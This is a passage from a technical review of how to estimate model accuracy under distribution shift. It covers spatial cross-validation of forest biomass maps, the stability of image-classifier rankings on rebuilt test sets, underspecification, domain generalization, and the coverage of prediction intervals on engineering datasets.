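|---|---|---|
| Random forest, ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Random forest, 44 held-out regions | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Mean of the training pixels, no inputs | – | 82 |

R² is the squared correlation between predicted and observed biomass. In the held-out regions, the model's mean squared error was only 11% lower than that of a model that uses none of the 36 variables.

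The reason is spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. In these data, biomass is correlated between places up to about 120 km apart. The pixels also lie in dense clusters, so a randomly held-out pixel nearly always has close neighbours in the training set, and these leak information about its biomass into the fit.

If biomass at two pixels has a correlation of ρ, the best linear prediction of one from the other explains a share ρ² of the variance. Predicting a pixel this way from a neighbour with a correlation of 0.7 therefore gives an R² of 0.49, even though the method uses no information about how climate or soil affects trees. At a distance where the correlation is 0.1, the same method explains 1% of the variance.

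The random forest was not given coordinates, but its 36 input variables carried much of the same information. Ploton and colleagues trained a model to predict a pixel's location from those variables, and its typical error was only about 25 km. A biomass model that used only coordinates was about as accurate as the original one, both near the training pixels and far from them. Coordinates alone also did nearly as well for a published global map of nematode worms, with an R² of 0.80 compared with the 0.86 originally reported from random folds.

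A common check is to look for spatial patterns in the residuals. Here the residuals from the random folds showed none, so the check would not have revealed the problem.

### Blocks and buffers

In spatial blocking, each fold is a separate piece of the map. Ploton and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Choose a block size slightly larger than the range of autocorrelation. They chose 150 km.
2. Group the pixels by location so that no two pixels in a group are more than 150 km apart. This produced the 44 regions.
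3. Run K-fold cross-validation with these regions as the folds.

A pixel at the edge of a block can still have a training pixel just across the border. Buffered leave-one-out cross-validation controls the distance directly:

1. Pick a test pixel at random.
2. Remove every training pixel within a radius r of it, fit the model to the rest and predict the test pixel.
3. Repeat this for radii from 0 to 150 km, in steps of 10 km.
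4. Do the same for 100 test pixels and calculate R² at each radius. Repeat the whole procedure ten times with new test pixels.

R² was 0.50 without a buffer, about 0.15 with a 50 km buffer, and close to zero with buffers over 100 km, where the model did no better than predicting the mean of the training pixels.

A buffer can also remove the only training pixels with a climate or terrain similar to the test pixel's, which would make prediction harder even if distance itself didn't matter. The researchers therefore discarded any test pixel whose conditions fell outside the range of the training data left at the largest radius. This makes the loss of nearby training pixels the likelier explanation for the decline, although checking ranges can miss unusual combinations of conditions.

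### The case for a probability sample

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that these tests measure the wrong thing. They define the accuracy of a map as a property of all N cells in it:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ (predicted valueᵢ − true valueᵢ)² ].

A finished map's mean squared error over all its cells is a fixed number, so an analyst can estimate it as a pollster estimates a share of voters. The analyst draws new cells at random, measures their biomass and averages the squared errors. More complex sampling designs also work if every cell has a positive chance of selection and the analyst knows that chance for each cell drawn. Either way, the estimate is unbiased and the analyst can compute valid confidence intervals. If the errors are roughly normal, 100 randomly drawn cells give the RMSE with a standard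 error of about 7% of its value.

Autocorrelation does not invalidate this estimate, because the test cells are drawn independently, even if some turn out to be neighbours. Some test cells will lie close to training plots, as they should, because some of the map does too. Removing them would leave a sample of only the parts of the map that are hardest to predict.

Wadoux and colleagues had other objections to spatial folds. Holding out a region often removes a whole type of environment from the training data, so the model has to extrapolate in the test when it would not have to in use. The analyst wants held-out cells to be far from the training cells but also wants to avoid extrapolation, and Wadoux and colleagues saw no way to do both. The result also depends on the block size or buffer radius, and they considered that choice subjective. Some advocates of spatial folds say that they are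 validating the model instead of the map. Wadoux and colleagues answered that nobody had defined the difference, and that Ploton and colleagues had reported the accuracy of a map.

They supported the argument with an experiment on a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle of the Amazon basin. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth, so they could calculate the real error of every prediction. They drew 500 training cells, fitted a random forest with 28 inputs and estimated its error in four ways. They repeated this 500 times for each of three layouts of the training cells: a regular grid, a random scatter and clusters.

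- A separate random sample of 500 cells gave unbiased estimates with little variation.
- Random folds were nearly unbiased for the grid and the scatter, but too optimistic for the clusters.
- Spatial blocks were too pessimistic, and buffers of 350 km overestimated the error severely in every layout.

The geometry explains the last result. With 500 training cells scattered randomly across a region of that size, a typical map cell is about 28 km from the nearest one. In the buffered test, that distance was more than 350 km, and each buffer could remove up to a quarter of the region.

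They concluded that mapmakers should not use spatial cross-validation to assess maps at all. But they conceded that random folds fail for clustered data, and that without a probability sample nobody can verify how close a cross-validation score is to the map's true accuracy. Collecting such a sample requires new fieldwork, often in places that are hard to reach, so most mapmakers rely on cross-validation.

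### Two target distributions

The two groups were estimating errors for different distributions of distance from the training pixels. If we treat 1 − R² as the share of variance a model leaves unexplained, that share in the buffered test of the central African model was about 50% next to the training pixels, 85% at 50 km and 100% beyond 100 km. The table below applies these figures to two imaginary maps.

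| Map | Next to training pixels | About 50 km away | Beyond 100 km | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging concessions and their surroundings | 90% | 10% | 0% | 54% |
| A much larger forest region | 20% | 30% | 50% | 86% |

Random folds give an unexplained share of 47%, which is nearly right for the first map but far too low for the second. Cross-validation with the 44 held-out regions gives 86%, which is much too high for the first map but right for the second. The model is the same in both rows. As with regions A and B, only the weights in the average have changed, and here the risk depends partly on distance from the training data.

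A later experiment by the four researchers who wrote the reply and one colleague supports this reading. In *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, De Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022) mapped biomass and soil carbon in western Europe from about 5,000 points in five layouts. One layout copied the positions of the central African pixels, including the large gaps between them. For that layout, spatial blocks gave the estimates closest to the true accuracy and even slightly underestimated the biomass error, while the other methods were mostly far too optimistic. For evenly spread points, spatial blocks were too pessimistic in all 100 repetitions.

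They also weighted each held-out error by the inverse of the local point density, which is importance weighting with location as the input. This reduced the bias for moderately clustered data but, like any reweighting, could not correct for gaps with no sample points.

### Matching the folds to the map

Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables and the challenge of assessing*, them, proposed a common principle: the predictions made during cross-validation should resemble those needed for the map. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, turned this into an algorithm that matches distances to the nearest training point:

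1. For every location on the map, find the distance to the nearest training point. These distances form the target distribution.
2. Test whether the training points are closer to one another than the map locations are to them. If not, use random folds.
3. Otherwise, group the training points by location, trying many numbers of groups, and merge the groups into K folds each time.
4. For each candidate set of folds, find the distance from every held-out point to the nearest point in the other folds. Keep the candidate whose distances best match the target.

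The measure of mismatch, W, is the area between the two cumulative distributions. If every held-out point were 2 km from the training data and every map location 30 km from it, W would be 28 km.

In simulations on the Iberian Peninsula, the method gave reasonably accurate error estimates for all five layouts of the training points. Candidate folds with a larger W gave worse estimates, and W accounted for 66% of the variation in how far the estimated RMSE was from the true RMSE. In a second simulation, which covered much of Europe, W accounted for only 28%, so geographical distance evidently leaves out much of what makes a prediction hard. The method requires the analyst to know the map area in advance, and it cannot create distances that do not occur in the data.

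Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, match environmental conditions as well as distance. They run leave-one-out cross-validation with buffers of many sizes, which produces tests at a wide range of distances. They then weight the errors so that each class of distance, and each class of a condition such as population density, has the same share of the tests as it has of the map. In simulations with 200 training points, only this method and a version of importance weighting with the same buffers had almost no bias in all layouts. Matching distances alone worked for clustered points but failed when the points over-represented one end of an environmental gradient along which the noise changed.

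Their real example shows that random folds can also be too pessimistic. Half of Germany's 503 monitoring stations for nitrogen dioxide are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution is harder to predict. For a map of the whole country, which is mostly rural, the weighted estimates of the error were typically 15% to 35% lower than the unweighted ones. There was no independent sample to confirm them, and the effective sample size was only 63.

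In the newest comparison, *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated the Amazon experiment and added two layouts, one that left parts of the region unsampled and one in which all the training points lay outside the area to be mapped. Distance-matched folds gave reliable estimates in every layout except the last, where random folds, spatial blocks and matched folds all gave overly optimistic estimates. In that layout, the area to be mapped differed from the training area more than parts of the training area differed from one another.

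### The area of applicability

When part of a map is unlike anything in the training data, the analyst can decline to apply the score there. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define the area of applicability as the part of the map where the cross-validation error should hold on average. They find it in four steps:

1. Standardise the inputs and multiply each by its importance in the fitted model.
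2. For each map location, find the distance to the nearest training point in this space of weighted inputs. Divide it by the average distance between training points to get a dissimilarity index.
3. Calculate the same index for each training point, using only training points in other folds.
4. Take the 95th percentile of the values from step 3 as the threshold, and exclude every map location above it.

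The published version of the method has a different threshold, which *waywiser* (2023) gives as the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range.

Meyer and Pebesma chose their threshold using 972 simulations in which they knew the true values. In one, with 50 training points across Europe and a response between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it.

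The threshold depends on the folds, so different folds give the same model different areas. In an example with 500 training points in 50 clusters, random folds gave an estimated error of 0.021 and a small area, within which the true error was 0.024. Holding out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.039 and a considerably larger area, within which the true error was 0.043. Each estimate was approximately correct for its own area.

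These simulations suit the method, because the response was a clear function of the inputs and most large errors came from unfamiliar conditions. The authors expect a weaker link between dissimilarity and error when the inputs predict the response poorly, as they did in central Africa. They also note that the error at an unfamiliar location can be small. Like GeoQ's support score, the index cannot detect a conditional shift. A forest with a familiar climate and satellite readings counts as inside the area even if the relation between those inputs and biomass is different there.

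Fold design can therefore account for a shift if the analyst can name it and the data contain examples of it. Inventories from many separate regions let the analyst test predictions in a new region of a similar kind, just as data from several image domains or engines allow a test on one the model has not seen. But the central African inventories date from the early 2000s to the 2010s and the satellite averages from 2000 to 2010, so no split of the pixels can show how well the model would predict biomass under a later climate.

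## Image classifiers: equal validation scores and unequal results on new data

When no split of the data can imitate the conditions of use, a held-out score may still rank models correctly, even if it misestimates their error. A correct ranking is enough for an analyst who only has to choose between models. Researchers have tested this on thousands of image classifiers and found that the ranking often holds under a shift when the scores are far apart. Among models with nearly equal scores, the ranking can be no better than chance, and on some datasets it reverses.

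### Two rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two standard benchmarks by repeating the steps that had produced the originals. CIFAR-10 has tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For CIFAR-10 they drew 2,000 new images from the original source, with the same mix of search keywords and the same labelling instructions. For ImageNet they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check them, as the original team had done.

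Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same. The table gives examples, including one older, non-neural method for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
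| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Cross-validation did not predict the drop. When Recht and colleagues retrained the VGG network on five different splits of the original CIFAR-10 data, its accuracy was between 93.5% and 94.0% every time, about nine points higher than on the new images.

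Importance weights would probably not have helped either. The researchers trained networks to distinguish the original CIFAR-10 test images from the new ones, and the best was right only 53.1% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Weights computed from such a classifier would all be close to 1, so they would barely change the score. But the networks had only 3,200 training images and could have missed a subtle difference.

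The drop seems to come from the share of hard images. For each ImageNet candidate, the researchers recorded the fraction of workers who said it belonged to its class. They built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. When they matched the fractions in the original test set as closely as possible, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. With images that at least 70% of workers had selected, it was 3.2 points lower, and with the most frequently selected images it was 2.1 points higher. The error rate evidently differs so much between clear and less clear photographs that a small change in the mixture moves average accuracy by several points.

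Another possible cause is the optimism of selection, since researchers had tuned models on the same two test sets for almost a decade. But each extra point on the original test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. This rules out the most worrying form of the problem, in which the newest models would have gained little on new images, although reuse could still have inflated all the scores by a similar amount.

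### Why many models fall on one line

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how a shift could lower every score and preserve the order. Suppose the difficulty t of the images in a test set is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier with skill s gets an image right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Averaging over the images gives

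accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

The inverse function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, turns this accuracy into a linear function of s. All classifiers therefore fall on one rising line if we plot the probit of the new accuracy against the probit of the old one.

Suppose the new images lower every probit by 0.5. Classifiers with accuracies of 98% and 90% fall to 94% and 78%, so the gap between them doubles from 8 points to 16. Classifiers with accuracies of 80% and 60% fall to 63% and 40%, so their gap grows only from 20 points to 23. The real data show the same pattern, with a steeper slope for CIFAR-10 because most of its models have accuracies close to 100%.

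Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such lines across more than 3,000 trained models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to large neural networks. The table shows how well a straight line fits the probit accuracies.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set of 2019 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set of 2019 | 219 | 0.996 |
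| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.88 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.54 |

In the experiments on CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data changed its accuracy on the old and new data, but the two accuracies stayed on the same line. This is the best case for relying on held-out scores, because tuning that improves a model's accuracy on old data also improves it on new data. To estimate the new accuracy, the analyst still needs to test at least a few models on labelled new data to find where the line lies.

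Miller and colleagues also worked out conditions under which a line must appear. Suppose the inputs of two equally common classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ, where μ is now a vector, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy whose probit is θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). The shift moves the centre μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and changes the spread to γσ. Substituting these values gives

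new probit = (α/γ) × old probit + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖.

With d input dimensions, the last factor is typically about 1/√d, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. For images with thousands of pixels, the term is nearly zero, and the classifiers lie close to a line with slope α/γ.

The argument fails if the shift depends on the classifiers, or if the spread changes by different factors in different directions. Adding independent noise to every pixel has the second effect, because natural images vary far more in some directions than in others. On CIFAR-10 images with such noise, R² was only 0.44. It was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

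### Fifty networks with the same score

A line fitted to models with accuracies from 21% to 83% is little help in choosing between two models that both score 76%. It predicts the same accuracy on new data for both, so which one does better depends on how far each falls above or below the line.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues measured this scatter in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much larger set of images. They tested all the copies on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation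 across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, copies of ResNet-50 two standard deviations below and above the mean would have accuracies of 15% and 25%. Held-out accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better, since every confidence interval for its correlation with accuracy on corrupted images included zero. It did correctly rank BiT above ResNet-50 on every test, so it was unreliable only for comparing copies of the same model.

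D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with nearly the same held-out performance. A simple version of their epidemic example shows why more held-out data of the same kind cannot separate such models. Suppose each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. A model with β = 0.2 and D = 10 and another with β = 0.6 and D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.1 a day. They fit the early case counts equally well, including any held-out days. Yet the standard equations imply that infections peak at 15% of the population in the first model and at 1.5% in the second.

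If every cow in the data stands on grass and no other photograph shows grass, a network that detects the shape of a cow and one that detects grass give the same answers in every fold. Their answers differ only on new photographs that show a cow somewhere else or grass with no cow on it.

Simple models can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Each model used different variants to represent groups of highly correlated ones. The models performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied much more on other participants. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. The researchers also trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training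 than on the standard test set.

### Datasets on which the ranking fails

In some datasets, the linear relationship between accuracy on old and new data does not hold, even among models with different scores. Miller and colleagues tested classifiers that detect tumours in tissue images, using slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation, but training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced it.

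The ranking of two models can also reverse in deployment. Suppose an object's shape identifies its class correctly in 85% of cases everywhere, while its background identifies the class correctly in 95% of cases in the training data but only 40% in deployment. A model that relies on the background scores higher in cross-validation than one that relies on shape, with 95% accuracy against 85%. In deployment, the background model's accuracy falls to 40%, while the shape model's stays at 85%.

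Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found reversals of this kind in several real datasets. They pointed out that researchers who select models by held-out accuracy would never find these reversals, because they discard the models that do best after the shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many features irrelevant to the class, can be enough to turn a positive relation between accuracy on old and new data into a negative one.

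A classifier that scores well on held-out data can also work poorly with a detector, which many systems include to flag inputs unlike the training data. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 such detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different methods. Detection improved with accuracy at first, then got worse as more advanced training methods raised accuracy further. An analyst who relies on a detector should therefore test it with the chosen classifier.

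### Leaving out whole domains

If the data come from several sources, or domains, the analyst can hold out one at a time, much as ecologists hold out regions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a testbed called DomainBed to compare this with other ways of choosing a model's settings. They hid one domain of each dataset for the final test, trained on the rest, and used three selection rules:

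- Training-domain validation sets aside a random part of each training domain and pools these parts. It assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation predicts each training domain from a model fitted to the others. It assumes that old and new domains are draws from a single distribution of domains.
- Target validation uses labelled cases from the hidden domain. An analyst facing a truly new domain has none, so this rule only shows how much better selection could be.

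They applied the rules to seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks in all. They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over the pooled domains, with eight methods designed for new domains. The table shows the average accuracy in the hidden domains.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training | Best special method | Ordinary training, without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
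| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| Target validation | 68.9% | 69.4% | 70.7% |

No special method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever rule selected the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that earlier comparisons had used weak versions of ordinary training, not that the special methods were useless.

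Leave-one-domain-out gave worse results than random validation sets, which is surprising after the forest example. About four fifths of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in which the relation between colour and label changes between domains. On the other six datasets, the difference is less than one point.

The smaller training sets may explain part of the remaining difference, since each model in the cross-validation is trained on one domain fewer than the final model. The score is also imprecise because there are few domains. In PACS, one of the datasets, ordinary training had accuracies of 88.1% on art, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photographs and 79.1% on sketches when each was the hidden domain. If we treat these four styles as a random sample of styles, the mean accuracy has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and more images in each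 style would barely reduce it.

Some newer methods score higher than ordinary training. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ordinary training and 87.3% for the best method, although differences in the underlying networks may explain some of the gap. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

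The training data of large pretrained models may already include the supposedly new domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated, and that the pretrained model CLIP classifies benchmark images accurately without training on the benchmark. Holding out the sketches in PACS does not guarantee that such a model has never trained on sketches.

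### Language models

Language models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, with different seeds. They fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models performed about equally well on the standard test, where their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90.

The researchers then compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with versions about a man or a woman. For each model, they calculated the correlation between how strongly it associated each profession with women and the actual share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so two models with almost the same test score could differ greatly in how much they relied on gender stereotypes.

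*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a more recent study, tested transfer between datasets rather than real use. It reports that seven standard remedies failed to close an 8.4-point gap for a malicious-prompt detector built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

### Error bounds from unlabelled images

New images are expensive to label but often easy to collect. Unlabelled images can help rank models, for instance by how often separately trained copies of each model agree on them. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), the rank correlation between agreement and true accuracy was 0.93 on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and 0.98 on microscope images of cells. The correlations were high even though the models' confidence was badly calibrated on both sets of images, which violates an assumption behind the method.

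Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, used unlabelled images to bound the error itself. A classifier's error is the rate at which it disagrees with the true labels, so

new error = old error + (disagreement with the true labels on new data − disagreement with them on old data).

The term in brackets is unknown without new labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore replace the true labels with a critic, a second classifier trained to agree with the first on old images and disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. If the difference in disagreement is at least as large for the critic as for the true labels, the new error is at most

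old error + (disagreement with the critic on new data − disagreement with it on old data) + a sampling allowance.

Suppose the old error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 5% of old images and 30% of new ones. With 5,000 images from each source and 99% confidence, the allowance is 4.8 points, so the bound on the new error is about 40%.

The critic must be simple, because an unrestricted one could agree with the classifier on every old image and disagree with it on every new one. Rosenfeld and Garg use a linear function of the network's internal features or of its final outputs. The bound therefore assumes that the true labels are no worse for the classifier than the labels from the worst simple critic. Apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so unlabelled data cannot confirm it.

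They tested the method on 11 image datasets and compared it with estimates based on the classifier's confidence. The table shows results for classifiers trained without special measures to make old and new images look alike.

| Method | True error was no higher than predicted | Average gap between prediction and true error |
|---|---|---|
| Bound, critic uses internal features | 100% of cases | 28 points |
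| Bound, critic uses final outputs | 99% of cases | 15 points |
| Thresholded confidence | 30% of cases | 7 points |

The confidence-based estimate was closer to the true error on average, but it underestimated that error in 70% of cases. The bound based on final outputs was less reliable for networks trained to give old and new images similar internal features, and held in only 75% of those cases. Such training leaves few differences that the critic can use to tell the images apart, so it cannot disagree much more on one set than on the other.

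For the same reason, the method cannot detect a pure conditional shift, in which the labels change but the images have the same distribution as before. Any critic then disagrees with the classifier equally often on both sets, so the bound stays at the old error plus the sampling allowance, however many of the new predictions are wrong.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a further problem with the critic's training. A count of disagreements is not differentiable, so Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic with a smooth substitute. Ideally, the critic should disagree with the classifier on any image that is more likely in the new data than in the old. Marchant and colleagues proved that with K > 2 classes, the best critic under the substitute still agrees with the classifier on images whose old density is between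 K/(2K − 2) and 1 times their new density. With ten classes, that range is 56% to 100% of the new density. The critic then disagrees too little, and the bound may be too low.

They propose the loss −log(1 − q) for new images, where q is the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's chosen class. Their proof that this loss always leads to the right critic appears to need another condition. For an image 1.5 times as likely in the new data as in the old, the combined loss is smallest at q = 0.4, regardless of how the critic divides the other 60% among the remaining classes. If two of those classes get 30% each, the classifier's choice is still the most probable class, so the critic agrees with the classifier when it should disagree.

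The new loss nevertheless works better in practice, giving the larger difference in disagreement in almost 80% of the 130 combinations of shift and model. At strict confidence levels, though, the bounds computed with either loss failed more often than they should have.

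## Seven engineering datasets: tuning and intervals as the shift grows

An engineer predicting a quantity such as the strength of concrete usually needs an interval around each prediction and a way to choose the model's settings. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested both under the same shifts in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They tuned 12 interval methods by validation and measured how well the resulting intervals performed on data increasingly unlike the training data.

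### Three conditions for each dataset

Most of the datasets have a variable along which an engineer might take a model too far, such as the age of concrete or the temperature outside a power plant. The researchers used it to create three conditions:

- For the random split, they drew training and test cases at random from the same data.
- For the overlapping shift, both sets spanned the variable's full range, but high values were more common in the test set. A case one standard deviation below the mean had an 82% chance of going into the training data, and a case one standard deviation above it had an 18% chance.
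- For the hard shift, they trained on one part of the data and tested on another.

| Dataset | Response | Training data, hard shift | Test data, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | Cured for up to 28 days | Cured for longer |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% |
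| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Lower speeds | Higher speeds |
| Naval | Wear of a ship's gas turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Turbofan | Remaining life of an engine | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide level | Before 1 December 2004 | From that date |

In the first five datasets, the hard shift makes every prediction an extrapolation. In the turbofan and air-quality data, the inputs overlap but their relation to the response changes, so the hard shift is a conditional shift. The turbofan data have no single shift variable, so the researchers created the overlapping shift by adding a fifth of the engines with the new fault to the training data.

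The 12 methods were a Gaussian process, two approximately Bayesian neural networks, an ensemble of five networks, boosted trees that predict a mean and a spread, three kinds of quantile regression, and four conformal methods. The researchers set a target of 95% coverage for every method and ran everything with five random seeds.

### Coverage under each condition

With random splits, all four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the test cases on every dataset. Some other methods fell short even on these splits, and quantile regression with boosted trees averaged only 81% coverage.

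The table shows average coverage over the seven datasets for eight of the methods. The last column shows the average interval width under the hard shift, as a share of the response's range.

| Method | Random split | Overlapping shift | Overlapping shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, mean and spread | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
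| Quantile random forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 0.36 |

The 88% for weighted conformal prediction under the hard shift is based only on the few cases where the method gave a finite interval, so it is not comparable with the other figures.

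Under the overlapping shift, average coverage fell modestly, but coverage in the worst subgroup was another 5 to 10 percentage points lower for most methods. In the concrete, yachts and ships datasets, the subgroups were bands of the shift variable, and the worst was farthest from the training data. The conformal Gaussian process and weighted conformal prediction had smaller gaps because their intervals respond to the shift.

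Under the hard shift, average coverage for the 11 methods that always give a finite interval ranged from 40% to 75%. The kind of shift mattered more than the method, with coverage averaging 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two conditional shifts. Coverage also tended to fall more where the typical prediction error grew more, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.74 across methods and datasets. The error grew 1.4-fold for the power plant and 70-fold for yachts. An engineer can measure this growth only after collecting new responses.

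On the air-quality data, the researchers followed one run month by month. The Gaussian process's intervals covered 69% to 74% of the hours in each month from December to March. On held-out hours from before December, the intervals from all four methods followed had covered 93% to 97%, so the earlier validation did not reveal the later drop in coverage.

No method was clearly the best. Lawal and colleagues ranked the 11 methods on each dataset by a score that combines interval width and misses, and their test for differences in average rank gave p = 0.63 under the hard shift. With only seven datasets, we would expect the best and worst average ranks to differ by about 4 places even if all the methods were equally good, and the actual difference was 3.5. A test on so few datasets could easily miss a real difference, so the result does not show that the methods are equivalent.

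The other findings rest on the same seven datasets. Three come from simulators and one from a towing tank, and each dataset has only one threshold for the hard shift. The five seeds show that the coverage losses do not depend on a single split, but they add no new engineering problems.

### How intervals behave beyond the training range

When there are no data near an input, the form of the model determines the interval there. The benchmark includes three clear examples.

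A regression tree divides the inputs at thresholds and predicts a constant within each region. Its prediction can't change beyond the last threshold, and *Engression* (2023) lists this as a weakness of tree ensembles in general. In the energy data, heating load rises with the area of glazing. At 40% glazing, the true average was 25.4 kWh per square metre, but the quantile random forest and conformalised quantile regression both predicted an average of 22.8, the same as they had learned at 25%.

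The intervals also stay where they were. The tree-based methods that always gave a finite interval covered only 2% to 4% of the buildings with 40% glazing, and none of the fast yachts. Conformal calibration did not help, because it widens the interval by an amount learned from cases where the trees predicted well.

*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) proposes a tree that gradually switches to a Gaussian process as an input moves away from the training cases. This makes the intervals wider, but their width then depends on the Gaussian process's assumptions.

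The main assumption is the kernel, which specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. Suppose we have observed the function without noise at one input, and its value there has a correlation of ρ with its value at x. The standard deviation at x is then √(1 − ρ²) times what it was before the observation. With the common radial basis function kernel,

ρ = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

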